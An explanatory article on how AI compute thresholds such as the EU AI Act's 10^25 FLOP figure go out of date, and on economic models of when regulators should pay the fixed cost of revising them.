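# How regulatory lag and revision costs affect the updating of AI safety standards

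## What AI safety standards set, and what it means for them to lag

AI safety standards specify which AI models developers must test, what the tests must look for and which safeguards must follow. Some are law, as in the European Union's AI Act, and others are policies that AI companies publish for themselves. Many rely on a particular number or test chosen to suit the technology of the time. As developers build larger models and train them in new ways, a threshold that once singled out the most capable models can end up covering too many models or missing dangerous ones. The time it takes to correct the threshold is the regulatory lag, and the money, expertise and political effort it takes are the revision cost.

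### Training compute and powers of ten

Recent AI law centres on an amount of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of basic arithmetic on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. People often confuse FLOP, which measure an amount of work, with FLOP per second, which measure a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) likens compute to the distance a car has travelled.

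In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip for AI data centres, which can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations (FLOP) would therefore take roughly 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week, and reaching 10^26 would take ten times as many.

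A 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research service, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, describes two ways to estimate the total compute used to train a model. One multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the training run and the share of peak speed the chips achieve, which is typically 20 to 60 percent. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed near 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent of peak, such a cluster passes 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days and reaches the model's estimated total, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, in a little under ten weeks.

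The other method, which doesn't require hardware records, counts six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) for every token (a word or fragment of a word in the training data). A model with 405 billion parameters would therefore use 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so the same total implies about 16 trillion tokens. Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That is much smaller than a factor of ten, but it could determine whether a model near the threshold falls above or below it.

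### Why lawmakers chose compute

EU lawmakers explained the threshold in *Recital 111* of the Act, which describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted over time. The approximation is based on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors on text fall in a regular way as training compute increases. Models with lower error also tend to perform better on practical tasks.

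Training compute was also attractive because a company can calculate it before training starts, whereas it can test the model's abilities only once the model exists. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets, and that a high threshold spares small developers. They estimate that renting chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million, assuming what they call an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

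The link between compute and danger is weak. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because it correlates with prediction error, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, and each of these correlations is weak. Erben and colleagues report that compute weakly predicts performance averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. A regulator worried about one ability, such as automated hacking, therefore learns little from the FLOP count alone.

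For this reason, Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get a closer evaluation, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. They cite the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their own risks, even though a large audience does not prove that a platform does harm. Pistillo and colleagues also want a filter, together with a mechanism for updating it. This agreement is not fully independent, because Lennart Heim co-wrote all three studies.

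### What crossing the EU threshold does

The European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to establish in advance, the article also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), only a handful of companies developed models in this class in late 2024.

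The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a provider, roughly the company that puts the model on the EU market, to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins. Regulators can therefore learn of a model before it exists, though they will not yet have anything to evaluate.

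Four duties follow, on top of those for all general-purpose models. Under *Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu prints it, the provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
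- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties with fines.

A provider may contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack sufficient support. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), suitable evidence includes benchmark results and scaling laws, and the duties stay in effect while the Commission reviews the case.

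The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on criteria such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. These individual decisions reduce the effect of a badly set threshold, but they do not change the threshold itself.

### The number, the metric and the tests

A regulator who finds such a rule out of date can change the threshold, the metric behind it, or the tests that models above the threshold must undergo.

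The simplest revision to describe is a change to a numerical threshold. The gap is the difference between the threshold in force and the one the regulator would choose today, most naturally measured in factors of ten. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because they thought the lower figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The Act still had 10^25 in July 2026, so anyone who accepts their recommendation would put the gap at one factor of ten. Their study does not represent the Commission's position, and a regulator with a different aim could want a lower threshold instead.

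Changing the metric, meaning what a threshold counts, can matter as much as changing the threshold's value. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on its main training run and another 3 × 10^24 on having a model write artificial training data for its private use. Recital 111 includes the generation of such data in the total, which puts the model above the 10^25 threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, and Erben and colleagues would leave out artificial data that a developer could reuse for other models. Either approach would put the same model below the threshold. A regulator could also move further from compute by adding scores on capability tests. Article 51 allows both kinds of change through delegated acts, which let the Commission amend details of a law without a new law unless Parliament or the Council objects.

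Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires testing methods "reflecting the state of the art" but doesn't name a particular test. Codes of practice and, later, European technical standards supply the detail, so experts can replace an obsolete test without amending the Act. This flexibility leaves companies less certain about what they must do. A company can calculate whether a model's training compute has passed 10^25 FLOP, but it may have to argue with the AI Office about which methods count as state of the art.

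The law defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which change from year to year. The number used as a proxy for those capabilities stays fixed until the Commission amends it, so revision is needed to keep it in line with the definition.

### Regulatory lag, from electricity prices to AI

The term regulatory lag comes from the pricing of public utilities, such as electricity companies, whose prices a public commission controls. Morgan's *Procedural Impediments to Optimal Rate Making* defines it as the time between a change in a regulated firm's costs and when its prices can reflect the new costs. If the cost of generating a unit of power rises by one cent in January and the commission allows a higher price the following January, the company earns a cent less on every unit for a year. If the cost falls by a cent, the company keeps the difference until the price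 changes.

Because of that second possibility, many regulators favored lag and saw it as the main incentive for utilities to be efficient. *Regulatory lag fallacy*, an article in the trade journal *Public Utilities Fortnightly*, disputed this, arguing that the amount inflation adds to a company's costs has no fixed relation to what better management can save. Regulators have nonetheless built lag into some systems on purpose. The Regulation Body of Knowledge's glossary entry *Regulatory Lag* uses the term for the time between price reviews and notes that under price caps the regulator fixes that time in advance, generally at three to five years.

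An AI standard's lag is the time between the change that makes a rule unsuitable and the day a corrected rule applies. It has three parts.

Recognition lasts until the regulator knows that the rule no longer fits. It can take a long time because companies keep much of the evidence to themselves. Among the developers of recent reasoning models that Erben and colleagues discuss, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute use. Some evidence also does not exist until late. EU lawmakers acknowledged in Recital 111 that people may understand a model's full range of abilities better only after its release.

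Decision covers the time from that knowledge to the adoption of a new rule, and includes studies, consultation, drafting and any vote or veto.

Implementation is the time from adoption to application, and under the AI Act it can take years. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for models with systemic risk applied a year later, the power to fine came a year after that, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A change to one number might need a much shorter transition than a whole new law. But even two years is long in this field, because the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, or 16- to 25-fold every two years.

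Each part of the lag has its own remedy. Better reporting by companies helps regulators notice a problem sooner, but it does not speed up a stalled vote. Delegating the power to revise standards shortens the decision, but only helps once the regulator has noticed the problem.

AI safety standards differ from utility regulation in who bears the loss from lag. An electricity company that loses money because of lag can request a hearing and has a strong incentive to do so. When an AI threshold is too high, the public is at risk but has no comparable procedure and may not know that the rule is out of date. Developers bear the burden of a threshold that is too low, and they know it immediately.

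### What a revision costs, and two explanations for delay

Revision costs come in four kinds. Officials spend time on consultation, legal drafting and, in the EU, translation. Technical work is needed to find out which number or test would now be right, and Erben and colleagues describe experiments on the efficiency of training methods as prohibitively expensive. Supporters of a change must win over legislators, governments and companies, and opening one provision risks inviting attacks on others. Those who must comply also have to adjust. For example, a company may plan a model under one definition of compute and find another in force before release. Some of these costs grow with the size of the change, but others are fixed. A consultation may take as many months to double the threshold as to raise it a hundredfold.

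There are two competing explanations for why regulators revise slowly. The first is that every revision has a fixed cost, however small the change, so even a regulator who means to serve the public waits until the gap does enough harm to justify the expense. Revisions should then be rare and large. The second is that some people gain from delay. Companies that profit from an outdated rule lobby to keep it, and politicians avoid changes that would lose them support. In the extreme case, which economists call capture, the regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. Revisions that relieve influential firms should then come faster than revisions that burden them.

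## How a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

Both explanations of slow revision assume that a standard has gone out of date. A compute threshold does so quickly, and it can end up either too low or too high. Developers use more compute for each generation of models, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but they also get more capability from each operation, which is a reason to lower it. Some of their newer methods improve a model while adding little or nothing to its training compute, and changing the threshold can't correct for that.

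### Larger training runs

*Trends in AI*, which the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced of their time) grows five-fold a year, or 0.7 factors of ten. Its 90 percent confidence interval for the period since 2020 is four- to six-fold a year.

Suppose a regulator wants the threshold to stay a fixed factor below the largest training runs. If the compute used in those runs grows five-fold a year, an unchanged threshold will be ten times too low after about 17 months. This takes 20 months at four-fold growth and 15 at six-fold. Three years after choosing 10^25 FLOP, the regulator would want a threshold of roughly 1.3 × 10^27 at five-fold growth, with a range from 6.4 × 10^26 at four-fold to 2.2 × 10^27 at six-fold.

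The largest training runs already far exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or about twice the threshold. The largest training run with a known estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about fifty times the threshold. Developers seldom publish compute figures for newer models, so the true maximum is probably higher.

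Cheaper hardware adds to the pressure to revise a fixed threshold because it lets more developers cross it. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million they estimate for a 10^25 FLOP run would fall below $1 million in about six years, which many more startups and universities could afford. Article 51 of the AI Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons to amend the threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect that this reflects a misunderstanding, since cheaper computing doesn't make a 10^25 FLOP model any more capable.

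Growth in training compute may slow. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit developers would reach around 2027 (90 percent confidence interval 2025 to 2029). If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, five-fold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. Leading companies have also expanded faster than the world's total supply of AI chips, but Epoch AI expects them to depend more closely on total chip production later. The computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate, a tenfold gap would take two and a half years to open instead of 17 months.

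### Better algorithms

Better data, model designs and training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B despite having 8 billion parameters to Falcon's 180 billion. The difference in parameters overstates the reduction in compute, because a developer can train a small model on much more text. Epoch AI's figure for training Llama 3 8B is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies about 15 trillion tokens at six operations per parameter per token. That compute is still only about a fourteenth of the EU threshold.

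The pace of these gains is harder to estimate than the growth of training runs. Heim and Koessler cite only a few papers that measure it, and note that researchers have not agreed on which kind of performance to hold constant. The table therefore uses two illustrative rates, three-fold and six-fold a year, and compares them with five-fold growth in training runs. Each column shows the threshold that would suit a particular regulatory aim.

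| Years since the regulator chose 10^25 FLOP | Same distance below the largest runs | Same capability, 3x efficiency gain a year | Same capability, 6x efficiency gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After three years, the regulator who follows the largest runs would want a threshold at least 3,400 times higher than the one who follows a fixed capability, and 27,000 times higher if efficiency improves six-fold a year instead of three-fold. The uncertainty about efficiency changes the result by a factor of eight, which looks small next to the gap between the two regulators. Better measurement would help either regulator set the number, but it wouldn't settle which of them is right.

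The AI Act gives grounds for both raising and lowering the threshold. Heim and Koessler read its definition of high-impact capabilities as referring to a changing set of models, so the threshold should rise with the frontier. But Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements among the reasons for amendment, and the most natural response to those is to lower the threshold.

A regulator that lowered the threshold to keep covering the same capabilities would soon have to cover many more models and developers. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chips for a 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP run cost about $260,000. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that efficiency gains make models below the threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it, but also bring so many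 small developers within reach of it that the regulatory burden becomes a reason to raise it.

### When training compute stops tracking capability

Raising or lowering the threshold makes sense only if training compute still helps predict what a model can do. Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation all weaken that connection.

Reinforcement learning here means rewarding an already trained model for good answers so that it produces more of them. Developers apply this and several other techniques after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning typically costs around 1 percent as much as the main run. A model trained with between 5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore match an unimproved model at the EU threshold. They suggest setting the threshold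 with improved models in mind and perhaps adding a safety margin of about a factor of ten. They doubt that such techniques could advance a model by several generations, partly because some of them work better on larger models.

They wrote that in mid-2024, before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which uses more inference, the computation a model performs each time someone runs it. Recital 111 counts only computation before deployment, so users' inference adds nothing to the total. Training compute is also harder to estimate for these models. When a developer doesn't disclose it, Epoch AI usually estimates it from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models with known compute. It did not apply this method to reasoning models, because their scores may bear a different relationship to training compute.

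Epoch AI judges that o1 and its successor o3 probably exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, since OpenAI likely built them on frontier models. The smaller o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably fall below it. If so, the threshold would cover the original GPT-4 but miss three newer models that are better at mathematics.

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that inference threatens the whole approach, because users could give a model below the threshold enough inference compute to match models above it. He thinks that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual inference compute might waste most of it, since getting past the point where improvement levels off takes substantial research. But he also reproduces results from ARC Prize's benchmark of reasoning puzzles, where performance kept improving across a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Counting inference toward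 the threshold would create a different problem, because the total would depend on how people use the model, so the same model could fall below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

The resources for this kind of amplification are growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

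In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this and other reuse of existing models can produce comparable capabilities with far less compute, perhaps keeping the new model below the threshold. However, someone must first train a capable model to distill. A compute threshold could therefore still alert regulators when a dangerous capability first appears, but miss most of the later models that reproduce it with less compute.

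### How many models will exceed the thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models each threshold would cover if nobody changed it. They projected the total compute that developers would devote to training, divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns, and counted the models above each threshold. Their 90 percent confidence intervals for the cumulative count are:

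| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 51–119 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12–38 | 45–148 |

They expect the number of new models above a fixed threshold to grow each year. With a relative threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year above the threshold from 2025 to 2028.

The forecast depends on developers dividing compute between large and small runs roughly as they have in the past. If they moved resources from training to inference, the same hardware would yield fewer models above the threshold, and the count would be a worse measure of how many capable models existed. The wide ranges also make staffing hard to plan, because an office with enough staff to oversee 103 models could be badly understaffed if there were 306.

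Kumar and Manning's range can be only partly checked against actual counts, because Epoch AI's list ends with releases from mid-2025 and there is no equally careful count for 2026. The list names 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that Epoch believes fall below but cannot confidently rule out. The 33 models appeared over about 27 months, starting with GPT-4. At that pace, the total would grow from 33 to about 55 by the end of 2026, near the bottom of the range, and any acceleration would move it higher. There is even less evidence at 10^26 FLOP. Only two models on the list have estimates above that level, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

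The compute estimates are rough. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, an error large enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

Epoch AI's own forecast, from May 2025, uses a similar approach. It projects each year's largest training run from investment, hardware prices and training time, then estimates the sizes of other models from the historical distribution of sizes relative to the largest. The median scenario has around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure ranges from about 10 in the conservative scenario to about 80 in the aggressive one, which overlaps Kumar and Manning's range of 12 to 38.

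These totals cover only notable models, such as highly cited or widely used ones, and count variants of one training run as a single model. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, count as one. A regulator who counted each variant separately would have a longer list.

A slowdown at the frontier would only delay growth in the number of models above a fixed threshold. The conservative scenario assumes that investment stops growing once companies finish the computing clusters already under construction, and that only one or two developers sustain that level of spending. There would still be 61 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, because other developers would keep reaching a level that only the leaders had reached before.

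### When to raise the threshold and when to lower it

According to Heim and Koessler, governments in 2024 imposed duties on developers of large models because the models might be dangerous, without evidence that they were. If testing shows that models of a certain size pose little risk, the regulator can raise the threshold and concentrate on larger ones.

Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but Heim and Koessler treat the pace of those gains as the maximum rate at which it should fall. A given capability may become less dangerous over time. AI could help defenders more than attackers, as it might in cybersecurity, or institutions could get better at handling attacks and failures. In either case, the threshold could fall more slowly than efficiency improves, stay where it is or even rise. But if the number of malicious users grows or society adapts too slowly, even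 models well below the frontier could deserve attention.

Heim and Koessler's classification shows how a policy can change even when its compute threshold stays the same. In mid-2024 they placed frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The EU threshold therefore covered the frontier and everything beyond it, while the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 US executive order applied only to future models. With the largest known run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same method would put the frontier between roughly 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26. The EU threshold is now well below the frontier, a choice that Heim and Koessler described as "a very cautious approach". EU lawmakers never voted for that extra caution, and whether they would welcome it depends on whether they cared about the most advanced models of the day or about a level of capability they considered dangerous.

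### Hooker's objection and the first-filter reply

Hooker thinks the search for the right compute threshold is misguided. Her main argument is that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which leaves no stable basis for a threshold. When she wrote, she headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models and so has a stake in how governments regulate them.

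She points out that no policy using 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP had justified choosing that figure over a larger or smaller one. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but these harms also appear in models far below either threshold. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities emerge at which scale, so regulators have no reliable way to check their choice. She would replace the fixed number with one that tracks a percentile of each year's models, and would judge risk by an index of several measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, adds that fixed thresholds could divert safety staff from harms that AI already causes.

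Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a poor measure of risk but think Hooker misunderstands the threshold, which is meant only as a first filter. They argue that harms that can arise from models of any size, such as copyright infringement, belong in rules for all general-purpose models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that until government agencies can evaluate AI risks well themselves, compute and cost thresholds "may be the only tenable proxy available".

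Hooker's examples of small models beating large ones mostly compare newer models with older or less efficient ones, so they are stronger evidence that a threshold needs updating than that compute has stopped mattering. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that frontier language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. That can be true even while smaller models catch up with last year's frontier. A threshold near the frontier would then be much more useful for spotting new capabilities than for tracking their spread.

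The reply that the threshold is only a first filter works much better for harmless models it covers than for dangerous models it misses. An evaluation can show that a covered model is harmless, and the regulator can then relax the requirements. A missed model gets no evaluation, so the error may go unnoticed. The EU Commission can designate such a model individually, but the developer has no duty to notify the Commission about it. Hooker's criticism therefore still largely applies where small models are becoming more capable.

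### What each error costs

A threshold that is too low imposes duties on developers whose models don't warrant them. Inflection-2, which its developer reported at about 10^25 FLOP, and Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, are on the same side of the EU threshold despite a 46-fold difference in compute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that if crossing a threshold only requires a company to register, the main downside of setting it too low is some unnecessary paperwork. The EU rules are more burdensome because they also require adversarial testing and protection against cyberattack.

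A threshold that covers too many models can also weaken safety. Hooker describes a severe shortage of technical staff in government, so officials who spend time on harmless models have less time for dangerous ones.

A threshold that is too high leaves dangerous models without mandatory evaluation or incident reporting, and in Hooker's view it risks becoming "decorative". The resulting harm is harder to estimate in advance than compliance costs, because it depends on what the missed models can do and who uses them, and it could be far larger.

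Heim and Koessler conclude from this trade-off that the threshold should be higher when the duties are stricter. A government that requires only notification can set a low threshold and accept many false alarms. If it requires expensive testing and security, it has more reason to set a high one, provided it has another way to find dangerous models below the threshold.

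## When revising is worth its fixed cost

If every revision has a fixed cost, the regulator has to decide how large the gap may grow before closing it. A small model, with invented values for cost and harm, illustrates what that decision depends on.

### The best interval between revisions

Suppose a regulator has just set the right threshold. The right threshold then moves by m factors of ten a year, so after t years the gap between it and the regulator's threshold is mt factors of ten. The harm per year is a times the square of the gap, so doubling the gap quadruples the harm. Each revision closes the gap and costs K, however large the change.

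If the regulator revises every T years, the harm over one cycle is the integral of a m^2 t^2 from t = 0 to t = T, which comes to a m^2 T^3 / 3. Adding the revision cost and dividing by T gives the average cost per year:

K/T + a m^2 T^2 / 3

Longer intervals spread K over more years but let the harm build up. The average is lowest where its derivative with respect to T, −K/T^2 + 2 a m^2 T / 3, equals zero. The best interval is therefore

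T = (3K / (2 a m^2))^(1/3)

and the gap at each revision is mT.

The compute used in the largest training runs grows about five-fold a year, so m is 0.7 for a regulator who follows those runs. If a and K are both 1, one revision costs as much as a year with a threshold that is off by a factor of ten. The regulator should then revise every 1.45 years, when the gap reaches about 1.0.

| Growth m | Revision cost K | Years between revisions | Gap at revision | Size of the change | Average cost per year |
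|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.45 | 1.0 | 10-fold | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 2.90 | 2.0 | 108-fold | 4.1 |
| 0.7 | 1/8 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 3-fold | 0.3 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.28 | 19-fold | 1.6 |

Making revisions eight times as expensive only doubles the interval between them, because harm grows quickly with the gap. A government that wants to revise twice as often would therefore have to cut the cost of each revision by seven-eighths. When the gap grows faster, revisions become more frequent, but the gap at each revision is still wider, because revising often enough to prevent that would cost more than it saves.

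The regulator doesn't need to find the best interval exactly. With m = 0.7 and K = 1, revising every year or every two years costs only 12 to 13 percent more than revising every 1.45 years. The general pattern also holds if harm is proportional to the gap instead of its square. The best interval is then the square root of 2K/(am), or about 1.7 years, with a gap of 1.2.

Revisions in the model are rare and large, as the fixed-cost explanation predicts, but they should become more frequent and smaller when the fixed cost K falls, for example because a legislature delegates the power to revise. Whether a change burdens or relieves the regulated firms should make no difference, provided K is the same in both directions. These predictions can be compared with how often, and by how much, the US has changed its export thresholds for computers since 1994.

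### A procedure that takes a year

In the basic model, a new number applies as soon as the regulator chooses it. If the procedure instead takes a year, and the regulator picks the number that is right on the day the procedure starts, that number is out of date by a factor of five (0.7 orders of magnitude) when it takes effect, and the gap never closes.

If the regulator still revises every 1.45 years, the gap now runs from 0.7 to 1.7, and the average yearly cost rises from 1.03 to 2.23. Revising more often lowers the cost only slightly, to 2.14 at the best interval. That interval is now 1.09 years, which means starting a new procedure about a month after the last one ended.

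A regulator with an accurate forecast of growth could avoid the whole extra cost by setting the threshold for the day it will apply, which here means multiplying it by five in advance. It could also aim further ahead, so that the threshold starts too high and ends too low. If both errors were equally harmful, the best interval between revisions in the model without a delay would lengthen to 2.3 years, and the average cost would fall by 37 percent. But the threshold would be more than six times too high on its first day, exempting models the regulator wants to cover. A regulator who worries more about missing models than about unnecessary paperwork would aim less far ahead.

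### Trigger-and-target rules

Economists first studied this kind of problem in business. A shop that pays a fixed charge for each delivery does best to wait until its stock falls to a trigger level, s, and then order enough to bring it up to a higher target level, S. Economists call this an (S,s) rule.

Eytan Sheshinski and Yoram Weiss applied the idea to prices in 1977, using a firm that faces steady inflation and pays a fixed cost whenever it changes its price. According to *Inflation, Costs of Adjustment, and the Amplitude of Real Price Changes* (Sheshinski, Tishler and Weiss, 1981), the firm should hold its price constant for equal intervals and then raise it in one jump. Each jump raises its real price (its price relative to the general price level) to S, and inflation then reduces it to s. A compute threshold resembles the firm's price, with the growth of training runs in place of inflation.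 Faster inflation makes the price jumps larger, as faster growth does for changes in the threshold. The price jumps may become more or less frequent, whereas threshold changes always become more frequent in the model with squared harm.

Sheshinski and colleagues tested the theory on the prices of instant coffee and noodles in Israel from 1965 to 1978, as average inflation rose from 0.25 percent a month to 2.9 percent. As predicted, higher expected inflation raised the real price that firms set when they made a change. But it also raised the real price at which they made one, which should have fallen. The researchers suspect that the missing effect of interest rates explains the discrepancy.

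One episode in their data is hard to explain by a fixed cost. The noodle producer left its price unchanged for 51 months from April 1967, while its real price fell by almost a fifth. It then raised the price by only 3.8 percent, and by another 7.4 percent three months later. A firm that pays a fixed cost per change would have made one larger increase. Both firms needed official permission to raise prices. The agency seems to have approved every request, but the researchers saw signs that price controls affected the timing of increases after the wars of 1967 and 1973.

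Real technology doesn't advance as steadily as m does in the model. *Optimum Pricing Policy under Stochastic Inflation* (Sheshinski and Weiss, 1982) models prices that rise in shocks of random size at random times. The firm still follows a trigger and a target, but the time between price changes varies. More erratic inflation with the same average widens the distance between s and S and makes price changes rarer. The effect is small at ordinary interest rates, because the firm acts as if inflation were faster by only the interest rate times the average shock. If the right threshold rose in jumps averaging 0.35 factors of ten, twice a year, an interest rate of 5 percent would raise the equivalent steady growth from 0.70 to about 0.72 factors of ten a year.

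The rule also holds more generally. Federico, Rosestolato and Tacconi (2019), in *Irreversible investment with fixed adjustment costs*, prove that a trigger and a target are optimal for a planner who raises a randomly changing quantity and pays a fixed cost plus an amount proportional to each increase. A regulator following such a rule would decide when to revise by the size of the gap instead of by date, so it would need to measure the frontier regularly, even in years without a revision.

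### Fixed, proportional and quadratic costs

Long pauses followed by jumps are evidence of a fixed cost only if other kinds of cost would produce a different pattern. Boettiger, Bode and colleagues (2015) compared three kinds of cost in a simulated fishery in *Optimal management of a stochastically varying population when policy adjustment is costly*. Each year a manager sets a catch quota for a fish population that fluctuates at random. Changing the quota carries a fixed cost, a cost proportional to the change, or a quadratic cost, which quadruples when the change doubles. To make the results comparable, they set each cost so that it reduced the value of a well-managed fishery by a quarter.

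Under a proportional cost, the best quota stayed constant between bursts of adjustment. Under a quadratic cost, it changed slightly every year. With a fixed cost, the manager ignored small fluctuations but made larger changes than if changes had been free.

Their results also show that not every pause is a sign of a fixed cost. Quotas above zero were unchanged from the previous year 20.78 percent of the time under proportional costs, 9.88 percent under quadratic costs and only 0.37 percent under fixed costs. In the fishery, a fixed cost was much more evident in the size of quota changes than in how often quotas stayed the same.

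A fishery manager who waits may find that the reason for a change has disappeared, because fish populations rise and fall. But if the right compute threshold rises every year, waiting never removes the need to raise it. If the cost of a revision is proportional to its size, the regulator then has no reason to save up changes, because ten small steps cost the same as one large one. A quadratic cost favors small steps. *Minimizing Volatility* (Jantschgi, Nax and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a move from 0 to 0.5 where the cost is the square of each change. One step costs 0.25, but two equal steps cost 0.125 in total.

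Long pauses and large jumps are therefore better evidence of a fixed cost when growth goes steadily in one direction than in a fishery. The evidence is weaker when a regulator responds to both larger training runs and better algorithms, because these pull the right threshold in opposite directions and it could fluctuate as a fish population does.

Boettiger and colleagues also found that ignoring real adjustment costs did more damage than allowing for costs that don't exist. Assuming the wrong kind of cost could be worse than ignoring cost. A regulator who believes large changes are disproportionately costly, when most of the cost is the fixed cost of consultation, would waste money by making a series of small revisions that each require a consultation.

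### The value of waiting

In the basic model, the regulator knows how the right threshold will move and waits only to save on revision costs. Uncertainty provides another reason to wait. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, compare adopting a law to investing in a productive asset. Lawmakers bear the costs before the benefits arrive, and they can't recover those costs if the law proves ineffective or circumstances make it obsolete. Waiting sacrifices some early benefits but may avoid the cost of adopting a law that fails.

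Suppose a revision costs 1 and would prevent harm worth 0.3 in its first year. A new training method has an even chance of making the revised threshold useless by the end of that year. If it doesn't, the revision will prevent further harm worth 2. Revising now is worth 0.3 plus half of 2, minus the cost of 1, which leaves 0.3. Waiting a year and revising only if the revised threshold would still work gives an even chance of a net gain of 1, which is worth 0.5. The regulator should wait, even though an immediate revision would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

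In this example, the regulator should act now only if the harm prevented in the first year exceeds 0.5, which is the revision cost multiplied by the chance that the revision becomes useless. If the gap were already causing preventable harm of 0.6 a year, waiting would be a mistake.

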